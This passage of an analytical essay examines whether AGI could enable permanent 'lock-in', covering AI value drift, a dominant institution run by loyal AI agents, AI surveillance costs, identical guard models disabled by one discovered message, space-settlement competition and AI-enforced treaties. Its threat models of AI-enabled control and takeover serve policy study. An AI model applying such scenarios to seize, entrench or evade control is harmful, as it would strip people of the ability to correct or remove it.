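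### Is the argument premature?

One could conclude that the theory of stable institutions goes far beyond the evidence. Language models change their behaviour in response to a stakeholder's email, another model's mistakes or some badly written code. Their preferences may not form a single ranking, and may not motivate them. AI companies spend a great deal on training models to follow instructions and behave safely, but GPT-6.1 Astra still fell short on qualities that OpenAI was trying to preserve. On this reading, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a kind of AI system that nobody knows how to make, and confident claims about lock-in should wait until somebody does.

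Present systems may instead drift because nobody has yet engineered AI for long-run stability. Companies want models that adapt to each customer, which is nearly the opposite of what founders of a permanent institution would want. The drift experiments mostly tested single models without resets, supervisors or votes among copies. Drift within a task also fell sharply between the models of 2024 and those of 2025. *AGI and Lock-in* is about what founders could build after AGI arrives, not about present systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest that training could produce stable goals, because if a system explicitly aimed at something very close to what its training rewards, the training would put little pressure on it to change that goal.

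The second reading is better on feasibility, because the faults of models built for other purposes are poor evidence about what a determined institution could do with much better technology and no competitors. But the problem may not have a solution. Engineers have a theory for working out how many copies of a file they need, and there is no comparable theory for goals. The closest practical attempts are the methods for limiting emergent misalignment, which so far work only partly.

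If AGI arrives while models are still this easy to change, the first institutions run by AI could accidentally lose their founders' goals the next time someone trains a new model. Control over training would then matter more than the original goals, because whoever decides which models to retrain and which successors to accept could change an institution's aims long after its founders thought they had settled them.

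## Could a dominant institution prevent its own overthrow?

Even if the founders prevent drift and their AI systems keep pursuing the founders' goals, other people may still want to overthrow the institution. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that nobody on Earth could overthrow an institution that meets three conditions at the start: no one can challenge its military or economic superiority, it can make as many reliably loyal AI agents as it wants, and it will try to keep its power for as long as possible. They call this a dominant institution.

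### Replacing the people a regime needs

In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had orders to fire on demonstrators mutinied instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Railway workers and power-station engineers can also badly damage a regime by staying at home. Human-level AI agents could do all these jobs, including producing the energy and goods the institution needs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that nobody could then harm the institution just by refusing to cooperate. Opponents would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could watch for that.

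In principle, a dominant institution could replace the whole population with loyal agents, leaving nobody to rebel. They mention this only as the logical extreme, and think it goes far beyond what stability requires. They also consider it excessive to have one loyal agent watch each person all the time, though this is a milder option.

Police have also protected people from their rulers by refusing to carry out cruel orders. An automated police force would carry out those orders unless its designers had built it to refuse them.

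### What would it cost to watch everyone?

Watching one person around the clock takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, and somebody would have to watch them too. No government could watch its whole population this way. AI agents don't sleep, and the institution would already trust them, so the main cost would be computing.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman used the 2022 price of renting eight A100s, AI chips made by Nvidia that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. The eight chips cost about $10 an hour, so an AI watcher running around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and one for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year.

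Prices have changed since then. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a March 2026 rental price of $2.80 an hour for the H100, the A100's successor. An H100 does roughly three times as much AI work as an A100, so about 2.7 H100s would be enough, costing about $7.50 an hour in total. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), using International Monetary Fund forecasts, puts world output in 2026 at just over $128 trillion.

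| Price of one watcher | Per person per year | For 8 billion people | Compared with 2026 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 an hour (2022) | $88,000 | $700 trillion | 5.5 times |
| $7.50 an hour (2026) | $65,000 | $520 trillion | 4 times |
| 2022 price after a hundredfold fall | $880 | $7 trillion | 5.5% |
| 2026 price after a hundredfold fall | $650 | $5.2 trillion | 4% |

Other measures of the 2026 price give similar results. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also reports a median advertised price of $3.53, which would raise the total to about five times world output. The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more, because if a human-level watcher needed ten times as much computing, every total in the table would be ten times larger. The totals also leave out cameras, sensors and the agents who would respond to an alarm.

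The price and the shortage of chips therefore make constant human-level surveillance of everyone impossible today. In 2022 the world had enough of these chips to run at most a few million such systems, less than a thousandth of the number needed.

After a hundredfold fall in price, surveillance would be expensive but affordable. *AGI and Lock-in* cites estimates that the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take 8 to 26 years. But GPU rental prices have recently risen. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than at the start of the year.

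These increases reflect strong demand and are weak evidence of how fast chips are improving. But demand would affect the cost of surveillance too. If AI could do any job, a chip used for surveillance could instead run an AI worker, so chip rents might stay high for as long as chips were scarce.

The institution could also watch people less closely. If cheap software screened everything and passed 1% of it to a human-level watcher, the watcher would see about 14 minutes of each person's day. At 2026 prices this would cost about $5 trillion a year, plus the cost of the screening. AGI might also make the world much richer, and in an economy ten times larger, $5 trillion would be 0.4% of output. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect there to be so many AI systems per person that even constant surveillance would take a small share of productive capacity.

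A dominant institution could reasonably expect to watch all its subjects if they were biological humans, but less so if many of them were digital. A digital person or a disloyal AI system of human ability needs about as much computing as its watcher does. However cheap computing became, watching all of them one to one would take about half of the computing spent on subjects and watchers together. Karnofsky points out that whoever controls the server on which digital people live can monitor and control everything about them. This may take less computing than one-to-one watching, but the institution would need to control the servers.

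Surveillance on this scale would also produce many mistakes. If each watcher wrongly reported its subject once a century, the institution would receive about 220,000 false reports a day. It would have the resources to investigate them, but innocent people would bear most of the harm.

### Which controls would be enough?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone so closely, though they describe this part of their argument as more speculative. It might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or settling parts of space that it didn't control.

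A rival army or economy large enough to threaten the institution would be hard to hide, but weapons are more difficult to guard against. The institution could keep copies of everything important all over the world, so an attacker would have to cause destruction on a global scale, but some future weapons might be able to do that. Preventing them could require extensive surveillance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that any civilisation that wanted to survive would need this surveillance, whether or not it wanted to lock anything in. Unauthorised settlers could also build a civilisation strong enough to come back and fight, unless the institution had already claimed everywhere they could go.

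Dictators also censor ideas, partly because their own supporters might come to believe them. Loyal agents would make most censorship unnecessary, since people could despise the government openly without putting it at risk. The institution might still want to suppress arguments that could change its agents' goals, or research into better AI if it relied on a weaker but more predictable kind. Its subjects could therefore have more freedom of speech than people in many present dictatorships. But it wouldn't need their work or goodwill, and that need has given past rulers some reason to treat people tolerably.

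### Disasters and aliens

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that a natural disaster would cause an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 10,000. If that risk stayed constant, a civilisation would have about a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. That would seriously limit lock-in, but the estimate is for a civilisation of living people who depend on crops.

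Pandemics wouldn't directly affect machines, and nuclear power or stored fuel would keep them running through the years of darkness after an asteroid strike or a supervolcanic eruption. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere. Much larger asteroids could melt the Earth's surface, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say these are significantly rarer. Future technology could probably deflect them. Computer viruses might in theory evolve by themselves, as biological ones do, but evolution needs copying errors, and digital error correction removes nearly all of them.

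From this they infer a lifespan of at least millions of years. But their argument is about the institution's survival, and its citizens might not survive with it. Machines could survive an epidemic that killed everyone they were supposed to protect, so an institution whose goal was to serve people would need to prepare for more kinds of disaster.

An institution that wanted to outlast the Earth could settle a few nearby solar systems, close enough to exchange messages with only a few years' delay. If it spread further, distant branches couldn't consult each other, but they could start with the same goals and agree in advance on a procedure for settling any differences if they met again.

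Alien civilisations are the main exception to the argument, because they might already be at least as powerful as the institution when it first met them. Each side could keep its territory if attackers couldn't take or destroy it, but otherwise nobody can say how such a meeting would end. The models that *AGI and Lock-in* relies on suggest that the first sighting of another civilisation is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that make aliens common. Aliens are therefore a reason to doubt that lock-in could last a trillion years, but hardly a million. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should make all but a few dozen nearby galaxies unreachable. An institution that controlled all of those galaxies by then would never meet outsiders again.

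### Attacks on identical agents

The authors' main uncertainty about these controls is cybersecurity. A hack that would cause only local damage in a divided world might cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised one. Physical back-ups don't solve this, because restoring a program also restores the flaw that let the attacker in.

The earlier calculations about voting among copies treated shared faults as accidents, but opponents would look for them deliberately. Suppose 1,000 agents guard the institution's most important site, and an attacker needs 100 of them to fail on the same day. If each independently has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, about ten will fail on a typical day, and the chance that 100 do is less than 1 in 10^60. Suppose instead that all the guards are copies of one model, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody discovers a message that makes the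 model stand aside. All of them would then fail together, and the chance of this happening within a thousand years is about 63%.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a serious attempt to destabilise the institution would probably take many steps, and that the institution would very likely notice at least one of them. They add that it could learn from each mistake it noticed. Both points are persuasive for conspiracies that involve factories and large numbers of people, but less so for a cyberattack, which one person with a computer might be able to prepare. If the attack destroyed the institution, it would also have no chance to learn from its mistake.

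They suggest preventing the construction of dangerous computer viruses, but that would mean watching programmers much more closely than the short list of controls implies. Cryptography, which Bostrom saw as a possible obstacle to forming a centralised singleton, could also help plotters hide from an existing one. Someone watching in the same room could read a message before its author encrypted it, but software that only monitored networks couldn't.

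The institution could use several designs of AI so that one flaw didn't disable them all. But, as with its judges, variety would make loyalty harder to establish. It could also keep some agents disconnected from every network, ready to retake control. But these agents would sometimes need new information and instructions, and would have to be able to tell which instructions were genuine. If they relied on a secret digital key, an attacker could concentrate on stealing it.

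Agents that simply followed instructions would be especially vulnerable to a usurper. Anyone who took over the channel for giving orders would control the army and the police, and no soldiers could mutiny against him. Agents that pursued the founders' goal directly might refuse his orders, but anyone who could retrain them could make them obey.

### Opponents with better AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a loyal agent watching a disloyal AI system might not understand the purpose of the system's actions if the system were much more capable at some tasks. They conclude that the institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI, possibly by banning all superior systems.

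This conflicts with some of the precautions against drift. An institution that chose a slow, easily understood kind of AI and then stopped improving it would give a secret laboratory time to overtake it. A ban on building better AI would prevent this only if the work required resources that were hard to hide. The hundredfold fall in computing prices that would make surveillance affordable would also let a secret laboratory buy a hundred times as much computing for the same money.

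The institution would still have an enormous advantage in numbers. A laboratory with one brilliant system and a few thousand chips would have to beat billions of agents, probably before anyone noticed. The laboratory's best chance might be a cyberattack, where numbers matter less.

### How much does the starting assumption do?

If no one can challenge an institution and it can make unlimited loyal agents, it follows by definition that its opponents have almost no chance on the day it takes power. The more substantial claim is that it can keep this advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1945, but it didn't use its lead to stop the Soviet Union by force, and the Soviet Union had tested its own by 1949. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this kind of case by assuming that the institution tries to preserve its power, which is a claim about motives as well as technology.

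The assumptions also have to hold at the same time. A group might become dominant before anyone knew how to make loyal agents, and its soldiers and officials would still be people who could refuse orders. The argument does little to show how secure the group would be in the meantime. How a group would become dominant is a separate question.

### Change by vote

An institution that nobody can overthrow might still be easy to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that such an institution could probably prevent revolutions while letting the population alter the system by voting. Bostrom likewise counted a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, in which the inhabitants or their elected representatives would decide its goals.

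For elections to remove a leader, the AI agents would have to be loyal to the voting procedure rather than to whoever was in office. If a president lost an election and ordered the police to arrest the winner, they would then refuse. If the agents obeyed the president instead, the result would count only if he chose to accept it, because voters could no longer force him out by going on strike or winning over the army. Constant surveillance would also threaten the secret ballot, since a watcher would see how its subject voted. Votes would stay secret only if watchers never passed this on, and citizens might have no way to check.

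## What if no single power dominates?

If no institution ever becomes dominant, states, companies or space settlements might go on competing for as long as civilisation lasts, and the values that spread would be the ones that helped their holders win. In his 2022 reply to MacAskill on Overcoming Bias, Hanson said MacAskill had confused two ways values might stop changing. One power with fixed values could take over the world, or competition between many parties could slowly make the fittest values the most common. Hanson doubted the takeover because he was sceptical that one AI system would suddenly surpass all the others.

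If a conqueror wins, the long-run future depends on who the conqueror was, so affecting who wins could change it. But if competition always favours the same values, it doesn't matter who was ahead at the start.

### A race for empty stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how competition would affect settlers spreading through space. A colony at a star builds up resources and launches ships to other stars, and each ship that lands on an empty one starts a new colony. Hanson assumed that the settlers' values vary or mutate, that each colony is free to act on its own values, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever lands first keeps it.

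Suppose a colony launches N ships, and has to launch A ships for one to survive the journey. Then at the frontier, where every star is still empty, it founds on average

G = N / A

new colonies. If G is 2, the colony has growth to spare. Some of its descendants could launch earlier or aim further, accept a G of 1.5, and pull ahead of everyone else. They would then be the frontier, and others could overtake them in the same way. The process stops only when the leaders are moving at the highest speed that still lets each colony replace itself, with G equal to 1. By then they are spending everything they have on ships, and on average only one ship from each colony survives.

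This result does not depend on the settlers' original values, and Hanson could draw conclusions about their ships without knowing who built them. If a ship has a one in a trillion chance of surviving a journey, halving the danger per light year raises that chance to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. A colony would therefore do as well sending a million ships that face half the danger as sending a trillion of the original ones. Hanson also expected very few colonists to stay far behind the frontier, so the race could leave large regions almost empty, with most of their resources unused.

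He didn't claim that his assumptions were the only reasonable ones, and advanced AI might undermine them. Selection needs variety, and if every colony preserved its founders' values by the methods in *AGI and Lock-in*, no hastier settlers would arise along the way. The outcome would then depend heavily on who the original settlers were, since a single hasty group among them could still overtake the rest.

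Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers go through many generations because they travel short distances, while settlers who travel very long distances go through few. Suppose ships fly at half the speed of light, and patient colonies wait 100 years before launching while hasty ones wait 50. If each journey is ten light years, waiting and travelling take patient settlers 120 years and hasty ones 70, so the hasty ones advance about 70% faster. If each journey is a million light years, both spend about two million years in flight, and the extra 50 years hardly matter.

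In his Forethought essay, MacAskill says that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. If so, one group could launch spacecraft to all of them from the Solar System, and conditions at the start would matter more because the result would depend on who could launch first and how fast their ships were.

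Hanson himself thinks that what people do can affect the outcome. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, asked whether our descendants would use up their environment as fast as possible or try to disturb it as little as they could. He said the answer depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

### A future that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi (2023) defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have picked. Such a future is not necessarily bad under this definition.

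Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land. Farming societies could therefore support more people, and they tended to win fights over territory with hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody made the decision.

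Something similar could happen to digital minds. If companies could copy and modify them freely, the most productive versions would spread. These might work harder or fear failure more. In an extreme case suggested by Bostrom, they might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. The minds that eventually had the power to stop this process might no longer want to.

People alive today may underrate this possibility because competition has been unusually weak in recent centuries. Many rich countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels and bear the economic cost without being conquered. Assadi gives two reasons why this might not last. Population growth could eventually reduce incomes to subsistence level, leaving little to spend on anything but survival. And technology has been changing too quickly for selection to favour the institutions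 best suited to each stage. If technology stopped changing, selection could catch up. MacAskill counts this technological maturity as a source of stability, but it would also give competition more time to shape institutions.

Assadi thinks that any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted, separate states could cooperate closely enough to do the same, or defence could become so much easier than attack that people could safely ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability (assuming that humanity survives) is at least

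P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have failed. With illustrative values of 70%, 60% and 50%, the result is 21%. Someone who gave each condition an 80% chance would get just 0.8%, so it is possible to be fairly relaxed about an evolutionary future without being sure of any particular way to avoid it. But the three estimates have to be independent judgements, and most people who are optimistic about all three are probably optimistic for the same reason.

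World government is hard to count on. Every period of history so far has involved competing powers, and Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth has left. He suggests that one country might conquer the rest if its economy accelerated first, as Britain's did in the industrial revolution, when its share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15%. He imagines that a country could go from 15% to 95% this way, but if it outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, it would reach about 76%. That might be enough to conquer the rest, though several countries could accelerate at about the same time. Nuclear weapons also make it harder for a rich country to conquer others. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more than a twentieth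 of South Korea's influence.

### Can good values keep up?

Selection would be much less worrying if good values were no disadvantage in competition. Shulman explored this idea on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The share of space the Eudaimonians could win depends on how much the Locusts gain by caring only about expansion.

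The gain might be small, because the Eudaimonians can expand first and enjoy the results later. Suppose launching ships to everywhere within reach takes a full day of the Sun's output. That is about one part in two trillion of what the Sun will emit in the next five billion years, and the rest could support happy people.

Joe Carlsmith discusses a general form of this argument, which Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). An agent that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way, and will differ only in how they use them. But Locusts, which only want to spread, don't need anything left over. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which no one who wanted to use the galaxy would do. The speed of light limits their advantage, since a ship already travelling at 99.9% of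 it can't go much faster. But that ship would still reach a galaxy a billion light years away about a million years after a beam of light, so a slightly faster rival could get there first.

Carlsmith distinguishes this from a wasteful race between groups who all want to use what they win. Those groups would be better off if everyone slowed down, so they have a reason to make a deal. No such deal would appeal to Locusts, because they want the waste. He acknowledges that such values may not be realistic, but gives other cases in which decent values might be a handicap. Decent agents may refuse to lie or steal, and may have to protect frail biological humans. Agents who don't care whether their values drift can also save the resources needed to prevent it. An institution that constantly tested, supervised and reset its AI systems would be using those resources, while a rival that didn't could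 put them into growth.

### Attack and defence across space

Defence-dominance means that territory is much easier to hold than to take. It has never lasted on Earth, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks it might be permanent in space if it still applied once all the important technologies existed. Star systems would then stay with whoever first acquired them, unless the owners sold them or gave them away.

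The most detailed recent analysis is Beren Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, each controlled by its own advanced civilisation. He considers three kinds of weapon: lasers, very fast missiles and invasion ships.

A laser beam gives no warning, since nothing travels faster than light. But attackers 2.5 million light years away see the target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* (2026) explains that they could hit a star, whose movements are predictable, but a habitat that deliberately changed course could be almost anywhere. Missiles can correct their aim as they approach. But a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from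 its launch, and the defenders would only have to push it slightly off course.

Invasion ships have to slow down at the other end, and they can't rely on anybody there to help them. As Millidge explains in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), they have to carry fuel for braking, and the attackers also have to accelerate that fuel. If a ship arrives at speed b and its engine expels exhaust at speed w, both as fractions of the speed of light, then the rocket equation gives

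mass before braking / mass after braking = ((1 + b) / (1 − b))^(1 / 2w)

If a ship brakes with exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, it would need 243 tonnes on arrival for every tonne it delivered if it arrived at half the speed of light, and about 2.5 million tonnes if it arrived at 90% of the speed of light. Settlers heading for an empty galaxy would face the same problem, but they could send a tiny payload and build everything else after landing. Invaders would find that much harder because they would be under attack.

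Millidge concludes that attackers in space would usually use up more resources than they could hope to gain, assuming that the two sides are roughly equal and well prepared and that known physics holds. He says he isn't a physicist and could be wrong about specific points. A civilisation that hated its neighbour might attack even if it expected to lose more than it gained, and a young civilisation could be an easy target for a first strike. Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident about defence-dominance in space.

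Millidge's conclusion also does not fully cover MacAskill's argument, which concerns star systems as well as galaxies. Neighbouring stars are often only a few light years apart, and most of the defender's advantages are much smaller over such short distances. In the war between galaxies, a habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second just after the attackers saw it would be about 17 light years from where they expected by the time the beam arrived. If the attackers were four light years away, it would be only about 250 million kilometres from the expected position, less than twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Warning of the missile would fall from 280,000 years to about five months. Defence might still be easier than attack between stars, but Millidge's case is much stronger for galaxies.

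Even very strong defence wouldn't end the race that Hanson described, because his model assumes that whoever lands on a star keeps it, so the settlers compete over stars that nobody owns yet. Strong defence would preserve whatever division the race produces, but that division will reflect the settlers' original values only if those values survive the race.

MacAskill's examples show how much could depend on the rules for first dividing up space. If the rule is finders keepers, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins gets most of space. An auction would favour whoever was richest. A formal scheme based on principle could go wrong if the principle was mistaken. Under all three, conditions at the time of settlement would matter for as long as the owners could keep their stars. Finders keepers would also give everyone a reason to hurry.

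### Treaties that enforce themselves

Rivals could avoid both the race and the fighting if they agreed in advance on who would get what. People sometimes manage this without a government. Assadi describes how, in the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. Nobody outside the community enforced the rules. But the fishers could see each other's boats, whereas rivals settling space might be unable to watch each other or might leave for other galaxies.

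Agreements between states are harder to reach because each side worries about what the other will do later. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed territory. But that country would then be stronger and could demand more, so the second may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

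AI might remove that worry. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build the terms of a treaty into all their military and police AI systems, which would then refuse to break it. Bostrom and Shulman have proposed "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce a deal. Either arrangement could outlast the governments that signed it, and could cover ships as well as armies if the parties installed it before the ships left. The terms would mostly reflect how strong each side was when it signed, so the balance of power at that moment could have lasting effects.

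Each side would find it difficult to check the other's systems. Assadi cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write code that looks innocent to experts but does something else. In 2015, the task was to write software that nuclear inspectors would use to check whether an object was really a warhead. The winning program changed the amount of data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping the real ones.

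That was a short program that experts could read line by line, but nobody can yet read a large neural network that way. MacAskill expects future advances to make AI systems easy enough to understand for such treaties to be possible in principle, while Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour honesty over deception. A treaty also binds only those who sign it. If a third group could build its own ships, the signatories would have to stop it or join the race.

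### Deciding between kinds of future

Karnofsky suggests that the long run could take three broad forms:

- In full discretionary lock-in, governments remove the causes of change and keep whatever features of their societies they choose.
- With predictable competitive dynamics, rivalry continues and fills most of the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, who may do little except strive for resources.
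- In true dynamism, the future stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people have deliberately taken measures to prevent the other two outcomes.

He argues that a century that settled which of these three outcomes happened would have a lasting effect, whichever it was. Suppose all three are equally likely today and the world ends up with true dynamism. Later events would be important and impossible to foresee, but they would be possible only because an earlier generation had avoided the other two outcomes.

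Even if competition erases everything about its starting point, the present may still matter, because people may be able to prevent competition from taking over. But a lasting difference is only useful to aim at if someone can say which outcome is better, and that is hard to judge. Assadi reports that futurists disagree about how good life in an evolutionary future would be, and nobody can estimate the value of a future that is unpredictable by design.

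He also doubts that people could do much to prevent an evolutionary future. Those who worry most about it tend to believe that competition has shaped history more than leaders' decisions have. If they are right, they should also doubt that their own decisions will make a difference.

True dynamism may also be the hardest of the three futures to maintain. Karnofsky notes that a society that opposes lock-in could change its mind at any time, while a few years under a government that favours lock-in might make it permanent. The longer the period, the greater the chance that some government will choose lock-in. Preventing this would take an authority strong enough to stop both permanent regimes and unrestrained competition, and Hanson thinks such authorities are themselves dangerous. Competition might make values converge in the long run, but he guesses they would converge much faster if people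 gave central bodies the power to regulate competition.

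## Would people choose lock-in, or reach it without choosing?

Lock-in could be feasible and still never happen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say in *AGI and Lock-in* that perhaps almost nobody would build an extremely stable institution to pursue a goal they could never change. But people who would refuse to do that might still want to stay in power, keep their enemies from gaining it, or survive a dangerous decade. Pursuing any of these aims could also make the future much harder to change.

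### Reasons to want stability

Some rulers have tried to entrench their regime or beliefs. Hitler wanted his Reich to last a thousand years, though it lasted only 12. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* includes the English example in a list of purges, along with the crusade against the Cathars. The two queens had opposing beliefs, so the urge to entrench one's views isn't limited to one ideology. But the list leaves out rulers who tolerated their opponents or gave up power, so we can't use it to estimate what proportion of rulers would try to do this.

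Longer lives would strengthen the motive for lock-in, because self-interest alone could make a ruler want to control events centuries ahead. MacAskill adds that superintelligent AI advisers could tell such rulers that they can stay in power as long as they like, and exactly how to do it.

Stability would also be easier to afford if AGI made the world extremely rich, because a society could pay for it while everyone on Earth still lived in luxury. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would tempt people whose wants are nearly satisfied, since they would hardly miss the money. Other people always have uses for more resources, for example because they want there to be as many happy people as possible. They would care mostly about how civilisation used the rest of the universe. That would take far longer than any unstable institution could last, so they would have reason to want stability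 too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would be harder to get groups with different aims to agree than to pay for stability.

Fear of other people's values might overcome some of that reluctance. MacAskill notes that leaving the future open can look morally reckless, since a fascist regime might one day take over. A fascist could reason the same way about liberal democracy. If each side expects the other to lock in its values at the first opportunity, each has a reason to lock in its own first, even if both would prefer that nobody did.

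The wish for safety may be the most widely shared motive for lock-in. If AI greatly speeds up research and politics, people who only want to live out their natural lives in peace may need much more stable institutions than today's. They might set up a central body to enforce treaties, and restructure governments so that inspectors could constantly check important AI systems. Once they had built all this, making it last a hundred times longer might take little extra effort. Many of the tools would serve both safety and lock-in, since surveillance that catches a terrorist making a biological weapon can also catch a dissident.

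In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi give an example of how choosing lock-in could go wrong. Terrorists have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently make society more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at every future time. If a surviving civilisation without the government is worth 100 units, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

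That calculation counts everyone who will ever live. The people making the decision would probably give more weight to themselves and their children, and might think a 1% chance of being killed much worse than a modest loss of freedom for strangers in the distant future. So they could accept a permanent loss of freedom without wanting to control the future.

### Does it have to happen eventually?

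*AGI and Lock-in* also contains an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. Suppose the chance is 1% per century. Then

chance of lock-in within 100 centuries = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

After 500 centuries it would be over 99%, and 50,000 years is a short time by the standards of this subject.

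The conclusion fails if the rate falls quickly enough. If it started at 1% per century and halved every century, the total chance would never exceed about 2%, however long civilisation lasted. If it instead fell by a fiftieth of its value each century, the total would level off at about 39%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a society in which permanent states stay unlikely forever must already have stabilised itself in some way. That is a fair reply, but a lasting ban on dictatorship would leave most other questions open, whereas a lasting dictatorship could settle nearly all of them.

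Nobody knows the rate either. Someone who gives equal odds to a rate of 1% per century and to permanent states being impossible should put the chance of lock-in at 32% within 100 centuries, and at no more than 50% over any period. The states also have to be permanent. If societies entered them at 1% per century and left them at the same rate, civilisation would spend about half its time in such states, and the first one would have little effect on the later ones.

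Even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to expect lock-in soon. At a rate of 1% per century, the chance of lock-in this century is 1%. Anyone who thinks that people alive today could see lock-in needs a reason to think the chance is much higher now than at other times.

### Entrenching power in stages

MacAskill argues that rulers could extend a short period of secure rule into a permanent one. He imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to find a way to stay for another 20, then use those to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

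Lock-in would be easier to start if it happened in stages. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a group wouldn't have to commit all the resources, have all the technology, or know exactly what it wanted to preserve at the beginning. It might at first want only peace and order, then become more confident of its values over several centuries, with no clear date on which it locked them in.

Whether the plan works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the rulers have a 20% chance of failing in the first stage. The table compares a case in which every later stage is just as risky with one in which the risk halves each time.

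| Stages completed | Years since the start | Chance of still ruling if each stage has a 20% risk | Chance of still ruling if the risk halves each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 30 | 64% | 72% |
| 5 | 310 | 33% | 66% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 11% | 65% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 2% | 65% |

If the risk is 20% at every stage, the chance of survival tends to zero as the stages continue. If the risk starts at 20% and halves at each stage, the chance of survival settles at about 65%, because the later stages add almost no risk.

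Because each stage is twice as long as the last, even the rulers who fail become much safer over time. Their risk of losing power is about 2% a year in the first decade and about 0.004% a year in the tenth stage, which lasts for more than 5,000 years. But halving the yearly risk at each stage isn't enough, because the stages also double in length. To reach escape velocity, rulers have to cut the yearly risk by the same proportion at every stage, and by more than half. In the table's last column it falls to roughly a quarter each time. If it fell only to a third, the chance of survival would settle at about 53%. Sandberg found that dictators tend to become safer as they get rid of rivals, but their risk later rises again, partly because of age. AI might prevent that rise, but it would be harder to keep reducing the remaining risks, such as a hidden flaw in every copy of the AI system that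 guards the regime.

MacAskill nevertheless thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, since AGI may arrive within years or decades. He suggests that the founders of the United States may even have done so. Their liberal values have survived in a recognisable form for more than 250 years and have become more powerful. If the US developed superintelligence first, and AI systems then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future in a direction they favoured. The example is easier to pick out in hindsight, since nobody in the eighteenth century could have foreseen which government would lead in a technology that didn't exist. It shows that early choices can have lasting effects, but not that people could have predicted them.

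### Seizing power with AI

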